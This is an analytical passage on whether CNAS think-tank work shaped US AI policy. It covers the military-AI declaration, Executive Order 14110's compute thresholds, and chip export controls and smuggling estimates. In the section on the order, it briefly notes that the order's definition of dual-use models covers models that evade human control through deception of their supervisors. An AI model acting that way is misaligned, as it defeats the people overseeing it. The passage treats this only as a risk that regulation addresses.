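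(The commission may have been a second route for the report's ideas. Horowitz and Scharre had both been consultants to it. Scharre declined any credit for the result, and Horowitz said that the commissioners "wrote whatever they wanted" after asking for advice.)

In December 2021, during United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the United States recommended a non-binding code of conduct, although many countries wanted a treaty. This is the best evidence against a large role for the report, because it shows that the preference for a voluntary text was official policy before Horowitz joined the Pentagon in April 2022. The preference also fitted a long-standing American reluctance to accept new treaty limits on such weapons. Horowitz shared that outlook, telling the CNAS audience that he had sometimes been sceptical of formal arms control for AI because it is a general-purpose technology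 and nobody had tried arms control for electricity.

His most plausible influence was on the declaration's scope. The December 2021 proposal concerned autonomous weapons, whereas the declaration covers every military use of AI, including software that only advises a commander. Horowitz and Scharre had argued for this wider scope because a bad forecast of an enemy's intentions could start a war as easily as a malfunctioning drone. But the Pentagon's principles already applied to all its AI, and the agenda in The Hague was similarly broad, so the declaration might have had the same scope without him.

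The declaration's general approach, a voluntary statement on all military AI with testing as a prominent part, counts as a documented link to the CNAS report because Horowitz, who co-wrote the report, worked on the policy. Most of the declaration's wording does not count as a documented link, and the declaration left out the report's most original measures. Without Horowitz, the United States would probably have published something similar, perhaps later or with a narrower scope.

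### Endorsements and objections

For more than eight months no other country publicly endorsed the declaration. *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral*, a CNAS commentary from April 2023, warned that the declaration "could easily die on the vine" without significant American effort. The United States made that effort, and on 1 November 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first endorsements, 32 according to Steene and Jenks. (Kahn gives 31, probably because she leaves out the United States.) Two weeks later the number had reached 45, as Wang reported in the South China Morning Post, and by January 2024 it was 51, according to Horowitz.

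In March 2024 the State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries at the first meeting of endorsing states. They planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Horowitz was proud that support went beyond "the usual suspects", and CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) names Libya and the Dominican Republic among the new signatories. By 27 November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, including Britain, Germany, Israel and Ukraine.

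China, Russia, Iran and North Korea did not endorse the declaration. Their absence is a more basic problem for a confidence-building measure than for a statement of good practice, because these are the countries with which the United States is most likely to have a dangerous misunderstanding. Horowitz and Scharre had partly anticipated this, writing that a code of conduct should ideally include the major military powers but that a statement by like-minded states could still have some value.

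Arms-control campaigners objected to the whole approach. In the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), Michael Klare called the principles "comprehensive and commendable" but pointed out that any state, including the United States, could endorse the declaration and then violate it with impunity. An official of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, called the declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". On this view, the declaration was a way for Washington to show that it was doing something while it continued to resist a binding treaty.

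Horowitz and Scharre had raised a version of this worry themselves. They wrote that a broad code without specific measures, though meant as a first step, might undercut the momentum towards closer cooperation. They also warned that principles "ring hollow" if a state's conduct plainly contradicts them.

Kahn replies to such criticism that the treaty talks deal only with autonomous weapons, a fraction of what militaries do with AI, while the declaration covers military AI without exception. She calls it the most comprehensive confidence-building measure that states have agreed for military AI, and expects it to work only in combination with others, as such measures did in the Cold War. Kahn has written with Horowitz on the same subject and helped to produce the 2021 report, so she is not a detached observer, but she is right that the treaty talks leave out other military uses of AI. The critics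 are also right that the declaration did nothing to stop a government from ignoring it.

### After the change of administration

The process stopped in 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. The United States may still formally endorse the text, so this is not quite a withdrawal. But no other government had led the effort, and by then the two-year-old declaration had produced one full meeting and some working groups.

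American diplomats still presented military AI as a force for stability at the United Nations that autumn. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), delivered on 27 October, argued that reliable AI would reduce unintentional harm in war and increase confidence in arms control agreements. But the United States voted against a resolution on military AI and international security in a General Assembly committee, and promised to reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It had supported an earlier version in 2024. Just Security places the committee vote in October, but Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, dates it to 6 November. The full Assembly later adopted the resolution by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations.

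The Assembly also voted 118 to 9 to demand that humans keep control of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The United States, Britain and France voted no. They had written the commitment to human control in 2022, so they presumably objected to other states imposing terms on their arsenals rather than to the principle.

At home, the Pentagon changed its priorities. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026). Horowitz and Scharre had warned of both adopting AI too slowly and adopting it before it is reliable, but Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He wanted new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he gave a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" the authority to waive requirements not set by law. Contracts for AI services must also allow "any lawful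 use", so suppliers cannot add restrictions of their own.

How far this departs from the declaration depends partly on what Hegseth meant when he wrote that the department must eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, test and evaluation, contracting and several other things. He may have meant that tests should happen faster, or that testing requirements are among the blockers. The end of the sentence, which refers to "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", favours the second reading.

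Defense One (2026) went further and counted "responsible AI" and ethical considerations among the blockers. The memorandum itself discusses responsible AI separately from the blockers, under a heading about ending "utopian idealism", in a passage on ideological bias in models and suppliers' restrictions on their use. Hegseth did not repeal the 2020 principles by name, but he told officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum. If a government cut testing to gain speed, it would be joining the race to the bottom that Horowitz and Scharre had described, and the declaration gives other endorsers no way to stop it.

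The summits continued without American leadership. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, the Biden administration joined more than 60 countries in supporting a "blueprint for action". Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that the blueprint called for humans, not AI, to make the key decisions on nuclear weapons. This wording had been dropped from the declaration ten months earlier, and according to Just Security, China refused to sign mainly because the blueprint restored it.

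The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its statement of 20 principles, according to Waldersee's Reuters report, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Neither the United States nor China signed, the first time that both had stayed out. Delegates told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some governments hesitant to sign anything jointly. By the end of the month, 40 countries had signed. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore institute RSIS, notes that the organisers announced no plans for a fourth summit and that the new text omits human control of nuclear weapons.

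That commitment has nevertheless lasted longer in US policy than anything else the declaration shared with the CNAS report. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Congress wrote a similar principle into the fiscal year 2025 defence act. In May 2026 the Trump administration told the other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that it would keep a human "in the loop" in all cases. Alexander Velez-Green, now in the Pentagon's policy office, wrote a 2019 paper on AI and nuclear stability with Horowitz and Scharre, but there is no public sign that he was involved in the decision.

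## Biden's 2023 executive order on AI

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. A CNAS author worked in the office that drafted the declaration on military AI, but no public record shows one among the order's drafters, or an official crediting a CNAS paper for any part of the order. Any case for CNAS's influence on it therefore has to rest on comparing what CNAS authors had already written with what Biden ordered.

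The order covered everything from immigration to copyright. CNAS authors had concentrated on frontier AI, which the order mostly deals with in section 4.

### What the order required

The order applied its main safety rules to "dual-use foundation models". The text in the Federal Register (2023) defines these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against dangerous uses.

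Such a definition is hard to apply to a model that does not exist yet, so the order used training compute as a stand-in. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the reporting duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

Developers above the threshold had to tell the government what training they were doing or planning, who held the model's weights (the parameters needed to run a copy), and how they protected both the training and the weights from theft. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Biden based these requirements on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence.

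A company training a model on 20,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would take about 145 days to reach 10^26 operations. If it stopped after 100 days, it would have used about 7 × 10^25 operations and would not have had to report the model.

No model was thought to have reached the threshold when Biden signed the order. Paul Scharre, by then CNAS's director of studies, explained the figure in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), a copy of the order that the centre's staff annotated that week. Officials had said they wanted to cover future systems but not existing ones, and leaks suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4, the leading model of the time, with about 2 × 10^25 operations. Scharre estimated that training compute doubled about every ten months. At that rate, developers would reach the threshold a little under two years after GPT-4.

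The order also required anyone who owned or was acquiring a large computing cluster to report its location and computing power. A cluster counted as large if it was in one data centre, had fast internal networking and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. Tim Fist, a fellow in CNAS's technology programme, calculated that reaching that speed would take around 50,000 of the best chips then available. Running at 30% of their maximum speed, these chips could perform a total of 10^26 operations in about 40 days.

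Foreign developers can rent American chips through the cloud without importing any, so Biden told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their services to train a large model. Fist identified a gap in this requirement, because a report was due only if both the model passed 10^26 operations and the cluster passed 10^20 operations a second. The 20,000 chips in the example above would not meet the second condition, since Fist's figure of 50,000 chips implies a maximum of about 2 × 10^15 operations a second each, or 4 × 10^19 for 20,000 chips. A foreign customer could rent them for five months and train a model above the first threshold without being reported.

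A separate provision concerned companies that make DNA to order, since someone could use their products to build a dangerous virus. The White House science office had to write a framework for screening orders and customers, and recipients of federal research money would have to buy DNA from companies that followed it. About four fifths of DNA makers already did some screening, according to Bill Drexel, another CNAS researcher.

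### What CNAS authors had recommended

CNAS authors commented often on frontier AI in May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate subcommittee for regulation. Fist wrote in an earlier edition of CNAS's *NOTEWORTHY* (2023) that AI systems should ideally be evaluated before release. Scharre said in NPR's *Congress ponders regulation of powerful emergent A.I. platforms* (2023) that licensing the training of very powerful models "probably makes some sense at this point". Caleb Withers, a research assistant, suggested in staff reactions published by CNAS (2023) that senators who doubted Altman's sincerity should call his bluff, because rules for the most advanced models would burden only a few rich companies.

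CNAS followed these brief remarks with detailed proposals on 20 July 2023, a little over three months before the order. Fist, Depp and Withers (2023) set them out in *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"*, which answered a request from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). A Commerce Department consultation that spring had drawn roughly 1,447 comments, according to NTIA (2023), the agency that ran it. CNAS does not seem to have sent one, since *Sharper* (2023), its July roundup of its work on AI, includes the White House response but nothing addressed to Commerce. Scharre also testified to Congress on 19 October, but Biden signed the order eleven days later, which left very little time to change a document of that length.

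The table compares the main proposals in the July response with the order.

| Recommendation in July 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold for the next generation of models, adjusted over time | 10^26 operations, which Commerce could change | Close match |
| Tracking of data centres that can train frontier models | Owners of large clusters report location and capacity | Close match |
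| Identity checks on customers who use large amounts of compute | Cloud companies report foreign customers' large training runs | Common idea |
| Risk assessments and evaluations before deployment | Developers report red-team results | Common idea |
| Minimum cybersecurity standards for those data centres | Developers describe their own security measures | Not adopted |
| Safety practices as a condition of government contracts | No such condition for frontier developers | Not adopted |
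| Licences to deploy frontier models, and ideally to train them | None | Not adopted |
| A new federal regulator for frontier AI | None | Not adopted |
| A review by Congress of liability law | None | Not adopted |

In a footnote, Fist and colleagues suggested a compute threshold of around 10^27 "bit operations", which would apply only to the few developers able to spend about $100 million on a model. They used a definition from BIS, the Commerce Department office that writes export controls. Under this definition, each operation is multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. The order instead counted ordinary operations and set its threshold at 10^26. Developers at the time trained mostly with 16-bit numbers, so 10^27 bit operations comes to about 6 × 10^25 ordinary ones. With 8-bit numbers it would be 1.25 × 10^26. The order's figure falls between the two.

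This very close match is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because two groups could easily have chosen 10^26 separately if both wanted to regulate the models after GPT-4 but not GPT-4 itself. That aim required a threshold somewhat above 2 × 10^25, and the next power of ten is 10^26.

The structure of the rules may be better evidence of influence. Fist and colleagues proposed a threshold in total operations for trained models and another in operations per second for rented computing. The order set thresholds of the same two kinds. They also wanted the government to revise its thresholds as the technology changed, and the order required the Commerce Department to do so regularly.

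The two documents also described partly similar dangers. Fist and colleagues named three areas of risk: dual-use science such as chemistry and biology, cyber operations, and deception or persuasion. The order's definition also includes the first two. On the third, they worried mainly about people using AI for propaganda and manipulation, whereas the order's definition refers to a model that deceives the people supervising it.

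Donald Trump had already signed an order on checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. Fist and colleagues cited it and proposed a narrower version for high-end computing, which they expected to affect far less than 1% of cloud users. Biden's order also built on Trump's and was similarly limited to very large training runs, but it covered only foreign customers.

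Gene-synthesis screening should not count towards CNAS's influence. It was not among the main recommendations in the July response, and Drexel described it as a long-standing priority of biosecurity experts. The lower threshold for biological models was not among those recommendations either. Fist had written in July that regulating narrow systems would be important, but he did not propose a numerical threshold.

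Of the five proposals that Biden did not adopt, the regulator and the liability review were addressed to Congress, and a licensing system would almost certainly have needed a new law. Their absence from the order is therefore weak evidence that officials disagreed with them. But Biden could have tried the condition on government contracts without Congress, because presidents have wide power over federal purchasing. Fist and colleagues had presented this condition as a middle way between voluntary and mandatory standards.

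### Other sources of the same ideas

On 21 July 2023, the day after CNAS's response, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to test any model more powerful than the existing frontier before release, partly with independent experts, and to protect its unreleased weights. The administration said in the same announcement that it was already developing an executive order, so officials had probably settled some of the order's contents before they read anything from CNAS.

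The order's rules on red-teaming and the security of weights probably owe more to the commitments that the White House had itself negotiated with companies than to CNAS, since the order required developers to report on much the same things. In the edition of CNAS's *NOTEWORTHY* (2023) about the commitments, Scharre called them a valuable first step that "must lead towards future binding regulations", and Fist wanted companies to prove that they had kept their promises. But both were commenting on a policy that the White House had already chosen.

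Academic work overlapped with CNAS's even more. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) published *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper on how governments might oversee the most capable models, two weeks before the July response. Its 24 authors included Fist. The lead author, Markus Anderljung, was head of policy at GovAI, an AI governance research centre, and an adjunct fellow at CNAS. He then helped write GovAI's *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, which answered the same White House request that Fist and colleagues answered. Another GovAI contributor, Lennart Heim, had written an article with Fist about how Chinese firms evaded chip controls.

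So a few people who knew each other's work were advising the White House through several organisations at once. An official could have taken the idea of a compute threshold from any of their papers. Fist's part in the academic paper is some evidence of CNAS's influence, but he was only one of its 24 authors.

AI companies were making similar proposals. In its June comment to the Commerce Department, Anthropic (2023) suggested that developers register large training runs with the government. *The Time to Regulate AI Is Now* (2023), a CNAS article in The Hill, described "a remarkable degree of consensus" at the May Senate hearing and noted that Microsoft and Google had released overlapping recommendations. CNAS's own staff saw this much agreement by June, so it is difficult to give CNAS much of the credit for the order that followed.

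RAND, a much larger research organisation that does a lot of work for the Pentagon, has the strongest rival claim to influence over the order. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had helped to draft it. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, and one of its senior researchers, Jeff Alstott, had both worked in Biden's White House, so they knew the officials and the process. Both also testified to Congress that year, Matheny at the House science committee's June hearing, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and Alstott before a Senate subcommittee in September (*Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, 2023).

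If Politico was right, RAND has a documented link to the order that CNAS lacks. CNAS may still have contributed, since RAND's staff could have read its July response or talked to the people who wrote it. Open Philanthropy, the main known funder of CNAS's AI work, also gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023. If it chose to fund people at both organisations who already favoured similar measures, they could have made the same recommendations independently.

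The one piece of outside praise for CNAS concerns *AI's Gatekeepers Aren't Prepared for What's Coming* (2023), Scharre's lead essay for Foreign Policy's summer issue. In December, Iyengar (2023) wrote in the same magazine that many of Scharre's predictions and prescriptions "have come to pass". The remark is about timing rather than influence, and it comes from the essay's publisher. Iyengar was also referring to several national and international efforts, not only to Biden's order.

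### How CNAS authors judged the order

Scharre welcomed the order on the day Biden signed it, calling it "a significant step forward" in reactions published by CNAS (2023). He said that the reporting requirement and the new testing standards would together ensure rigorous tests before public release. Three days later, his notes on the full text were more cautious. He noted that companies had to report their test results, but the order did not explain what would happen if officials found a company's safety measures inadequate, and it did not require companies to get approval before releasing a model.

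Fist had raised the same problem before he saw the order's full text. He liked much of it, but pointed out that a president cannot create regulatory powers that Congress has not granted, and that anyone who wanted "more toothy regulation" would probably have to wait for legislation. This in effect applied to his own July proposals, since the main thing missing from the order was the licensing system he wanted.

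CNAS staff disagreed about thresholds. Vivek Chilukuri, who ran the technology programme, warned that rules based on specific technical thresholds could become outdated as AI changed. In the same document, Scharre answered this kind of criticism by pointing to the Commerce Department's duty to update the numbers. He has also called compute a "crude proxy" for capability, so he was defending the threshold as workable rather than accurate. Fist and colleagues had made a similar concession in the July response, where they expected better algorithms to reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model and wanted evaluations of individual models to back up any threshold.

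Scharre examined the problem in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, which CNAS published in March 2024. He projected that by the late 2020s or early 2030s developers could be training models with about 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, and that better algorithms could bring the effective increase to about a million times. As spending grew, more models would exceed a fixed threshold, including some no longer near the frontier, while developers with efficient methods could build dangerous models below it. The report came out more than four months after the order and cannot have influenced it, but it gave BIS a reason to keep revising the threshold.

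Scharre also wanted stronger measures on open models, whose weights anyone can download. He suggested export controls to stop companies from publishing the weights of the most advanced dual-use models, because Chinese laboratories could otherwise use them without restricted chips. In July, Fist had raised the possibility of controls on frontier models. Biden's order required only a public consultation and a report on open models.

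### From the order to its revocation

In January 2024, the Commerce Department began using the Defense Production Act to require reports from developers, and it proposed the rule on foreign cloud customers. In September, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed requiring developers and cluster owners to report every quarter. This first attempt at a permanent rule kept the original main thresholds of 10^26 operations for a model and 10^20 operations a second for a cluster, although CNAS authors had asked for thresholds that would change with the technology. BIS had finalized neither proposal when Biden left office.

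CNAS played a small part in carrying out the order's wider programme. In February 2024 it announced that it had joined a consortium under the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor (CNAS, 2024). The consortium had more than 200 members, so membership is not evidence of special access.

The order had also asked for a national security memorandum on AI within 270 days, or by late July 2024, but Biden did not sign it until 24 October. The White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made the AI Safety Institute the main point of contact for companies that wanted the government to test their models, and told the institute to seek voluntary tests before models were released. It also asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop classified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks. Fist and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that the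 NSA could advise evaluators on dangerous cyber capabilities. The two proposals are only loosely similar, and the NSA was an obvious choice for the job, so the resemblance shows a shared idea at most.

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation ended the reporting duties for developers and cluster owners and removed the main support for the plan for cloud reports. These were the provisions that most resembled the CNAS response.

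After Trump revoked the order, companies could still use the voluntary guidance it had commissioned on testing and secure development, and the AI Safety Institute continued under a new name. The revocation did not cancel the October memorandum, although Trump ordered a review of all Biden's national security memoranda. Gene-synthesis screening also remained a policy, and in May 2025 Trump told officials to revise or replace the framework the White House had written for it.

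Cloud access came up again in export controls. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) explains that in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled chips. For nearly twenty years, cloud companies had worked on the understanding that selling computing power was not an export. BIS issued an interim rule on Chinese companies' remote access on 16 November 2026. Biden's plan would have made cloud companies report what their foreign customers were training, whereas export controls can require a licence before the customer gets access.

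Trump returned to the issue of testing frontier models on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

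According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Trump's new order uses a classified process to measure a model's cyber capabilities and determine whether it is a "covered frontier model". Testing capabilities avoids the weakness of compute thresholds that Fist and colleagues had acknowledged in 2023, when they also recommended evaluating individual models. But they wanted evaluations to support a licence that the government could refuse, whereas Trump's order allows developers to release a model without offering early access.

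## Export controls on AI chips under Biden

The Biden administration restricted AI chip sales in three main steps, in October 2022, October 2023 and January 2025. Each of the later rules dealt largely with ways around the earlier ones. CNAS authors wrote a lot about the subject, especially in 2023, and published some of their proposals months before a rule and others days after one.

### October 2022: the first rule

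On 7 October 2022 BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control office, announced that companies would need a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips, computers containing them, or equipment for making advanced chips. The rule also applied to chips that foreign companies made with American technology. BIS later explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that China could use such chips to train AI models that would help it design weapons of mass destruction, modernise its armed forces and run mass surveillance. American firms could still sell China less advanced chips, which limited their losses, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*.

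SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars* explains that the rule covered only chips that met two conditions. A chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it was working on, also had to be at least 4,800. Nvidia's A100, a common chip for training AI, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992. It also exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so China could no longer buy it without a licence.

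People who trace this rule's origins usually credit Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), not CNAS. Jason Matheny, later the president of RAND, founded CSET in 2019. He and Tarun Chhabra, a CSET fellow, joined Biden's White House in early 2021. Chhabra became senior director for technology and national security at the NSC, a post David Feith later held. Saif Khan, who wrote much of CSET's research on global chip production, also went to the NSC.

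Khan and Carrick Flynn had argued in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (2020) that democracies should jointly deny China the equipment to make advanced chips. The October rule restricted that equipment, and by then one of the two had joined the White House technology policy staff, so CSET has a documented link to the equipment controls. Its link to the chip controls is weaker, because Khan and Flynn mostly wanted China to keep buying chips from abroad, and the rule cut off the most advanced ones. CSET's *Silicon Twist* (June 2022) gave officials a reason to go further. It examined Chinese military purchasing records and found that American companies had designed nearly all of the 97 AI chips it could identify.

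CNAS's work in these years focused more on alliances. *Common Code* (2020), by Martijn Rasser and colleagues, proposed that leading democracies coordinate their technology policies, including export controls. Khan and Flynn also wanted coordination, so even this position was not distinctive to CNAS. The administration still acted alone, and the Dutch and Japanese governments announced their own controls only in March 2023, according to CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*. Emily Kilcrease, who runs CNAS's programme on energy, economics and security, recalled in CNAS's reactions to the 2023 update that the first rule had seemed risky partly because the United States was acting alone.

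The 2022 rule shows at most that CNAS and the Biden administration had an idea in common, even though Kurt Campbell and Peter Harrell, both previously affiliated with CNAS, worked at the National Security Council before it was issued.

### The October 2023 update

Nvidia responded to the first rule by making chips that fell just outside it. The A800 was an A100 with its connection speed cut to 400 gigabytes a second, as CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes. It did not meet the first of the rule's two conditions, so Nvidia could legally sell it to China. By October 2023, Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s, which were similarly modified versions of its newer H100, according to SemiAnalysis.

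On 17 October 2023, BIS announced an update that dropped the connection-speed condition. BIS instead classified chips by total performance, "performance density" (performance divided by chip area), and whether they were meant for data centres. According to CSET, BIS had concluded that the modified chips were nearly as good as the originals for training AI models.

The update also required exporters to get a licence to sell the chips to several dozen countries besides China, mainly to stop resale. BIS would normally refuse licences for Macau and the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, and normally grant them for the others. According to a summary by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a separate provision required a licence for sales to any company headquartered in one of the embargoed countries, wherever the buyer was located. A Chinese company could therefore no longer buy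 the chips for a data centre in Singapore unless the seller had a licence.

CNAS authors had written about parts of this beforehand. CSET's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, published in May 2023 by researchers from CSET and CNAS, warned that Chinese companies could reach similar performance by combining chips that the rule did not cover. BIS closed this gap in October. But Nvidia was selling the A800 openly, and officials did not need a think tank to learn about it. The change to the chip thresholds therefore counts as a common idea.

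*How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (Schneider, Fist and Heim, 2023), first published in Foreign Policy, said that the United States could restrict chip exports to Chinese cloud companies with data centres outside China if they would not cooperate with checks on their customers. BIS's headquarters provision had much the same effect, although it applied to every kind of company, whether or not it had refused to cooperate. On the day the provision was announced, Fist said that it might keep Chinese cloud providers from acquiring controlled chips.

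The provision closely matches the article, but the article appeared only about three months before the rule. Chip rules go through several government departments, the industry and allied governments, and ChinaTalk's *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo* puts the usual gap between updates at a year. BIS had probably chosen its main measures by the summer. The article may have encouraged officials who already favoured the provision, but it probably did not give them the idea.

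Some CNAS authors wanted narrower controls but did not get them. *The Cloud Can Solve America's AI Problems* (2023), a CNAS commentary published ten days before the update, called the existing controls "too blunt an instrument" because they stopped sales to every Chinese buyer, including businesses with harmless uses for the chips. BIS kept that ban and extended it to more chips.

### Access through the cloud

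The 2022 rule did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips through the cloud, because BIS treated cloud computing as a service and regulated only goods, software and technology.

The CSET and CNAS researchers pointed this out in May 2023, but recommended against controlling cloud access for everyone in China. BIS could have restricted only American companies and individuals, so Chinese customers could have moved to foreign providers. Cloud providers also did not have to know where their customers were or which chips those customers were using. Schneider and colleagues also called a blanket ban a mistake. They proposed identity checks modelled on banks' anti-money-laundering rules, with the strictest checks for customers who want thousands of chips at once.

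BIS left the issue of cloud access open in October 2023 and asked for comments on it, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Kilcrease listed it among the problems still to solve. Biden first tried to solve it through his executive order on AI, and the bill on remote access was still before Congress in May 2026, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). CNAS authors identified this gap early, but so did others, and the government took years to act.

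Fist also found a possible weakness in the new chip thresholds. The calculation of performance density used the area of all the logic on a chip, including parts that do nothing for AI, so a designer could lower the figure by adding unneeded area. Making a chip 10% larger without changing its performance would reduce its density by about 9%.

### The smuggling report

Fist and Erich Grunewald published their main proposals on enforcement in CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* on 24 October 2023, a week after BIS announced the update. The report and the rule both deal with the diversion of chips through other countries, but the report could have influenced the rule only if officials saw a draft months earlier.

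There are two weak signs of earlier contact or publication. Fist and Grunewald wrote that they had consulted export-control experts in government and industry to improve their proposals, but did not say when or in which agencies. The report also built on *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023), a longer study from another think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. That study is dated 4 October, only 13 days before the announcement. In any case, BIS did not adopt the report's most distinctive proposals in the 2023 update, so there is little influence to explain.

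Fist and Grunewald thought smugglers had probably brought hundreds of controlled chips into China in 2023, or perhaps a few thousand. Schneider and colleagues had repeated a press figure of 40,000 to 50,000 restricted chips already in China, which is compatible with that estimate if Chinese companies bought most of them before the ban. Fist and Grunewald expected smuggling to grow to thousands or tens of thousands of chips a year if it became organised, but their simulations ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands. In CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), they estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand had entered in 2024.

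The central proposal was a chip registry, in which sellers would register each chip and owners would report any resale, loss or destruction. BIS did not know where exported chips were supposed to be, so it could not easily tell when some had gone missing. Every two weeks, BIS would pick chips at random and require their owners to produce them at short notice, for instance by mailing them to a US commercial office in the region.

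The scheme relies on inspectors being able to detect large-scale smuggling from a small sample. If smugglers have taken 10,000 of 1 million exported chips, a randomly chosen chip has a 1% chance of being missing, and the chance that *n* inspections all fail to find a missing chip is 0.99ⁿ. This falls to 10% after about 229 inspections. BIS would have a 90% chance of detecting smuggling on that scale if it inspected 229 chips every six months, or roughly 460 a year. Fist and Grunewald estimate that a pilot would cost under $1 million, and that a permanent programme able to inspect 30,000 chips a year would cost $10 million to $12 million a year.

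Such a programme would be much worse at finding small thefts. To be as likely to notice 100 missing chips out of a million, BIS would need about 23,000 inspections every six months, more than the permanent programme could carry out. Fist and Grunewald accepted this weakness because a laboratory needs thousands of chips to train a leading general-purpose model.

Other proposals were less unusual. Exporters would need a licence, or have to file a report, only for high-volume sales. BIS might approve a trustworthy buyer once, then let it buy as many chips as it liked. Governments in Southeast Asia and elsewhere would run their own checks on buyers, perhaps in return for a trade agreement, and Congress would give BIS about $57 million more a year.

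### The comment to BIS

BIS had asked for comments on the 2023 update, which gave Fist and Grunewald a formal way to present these ideas. Their response, CNAS's *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024), is dated 21 February 2024 on the centre's website. They may have sent it earlier, since BIS (2023) had set a deadline of 17 January.

They praised the update and again argued for a registry and random inspections. They also asked BIS to create new country groups based on the risk that buyers there would divert AI chips, and to adopt an explicit strategy for all its AI controls, from chip-making equipment to cloud services and models.

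The request for a strategy rested on the argument that BIS needed to decide which AI models it was trying to stop before it could know how much chip smuggling it could tolerate. BIS said that it wanted to prevent China from using AI for purposes ranging from surveillance to weapons design. A large general-purpose model requires thousands of controlled chips, but a specialised model for image recognition or predicting protein sequences might need only tens or hundreds, and its developer could perhaps use gaming chips instead. Controls that work fairly well against large general-purpose models may therefore do almost nothing against specialised ones.

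### The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025

In December 2024 the administration restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips. It issued its last major rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. The AI Diffusion Framework, as it is usually called, extended the licence requirement for advanced AI chips to the whole world, with exceptions. It also controlled, for the first time, exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, which are models whose developers keep the weights private.

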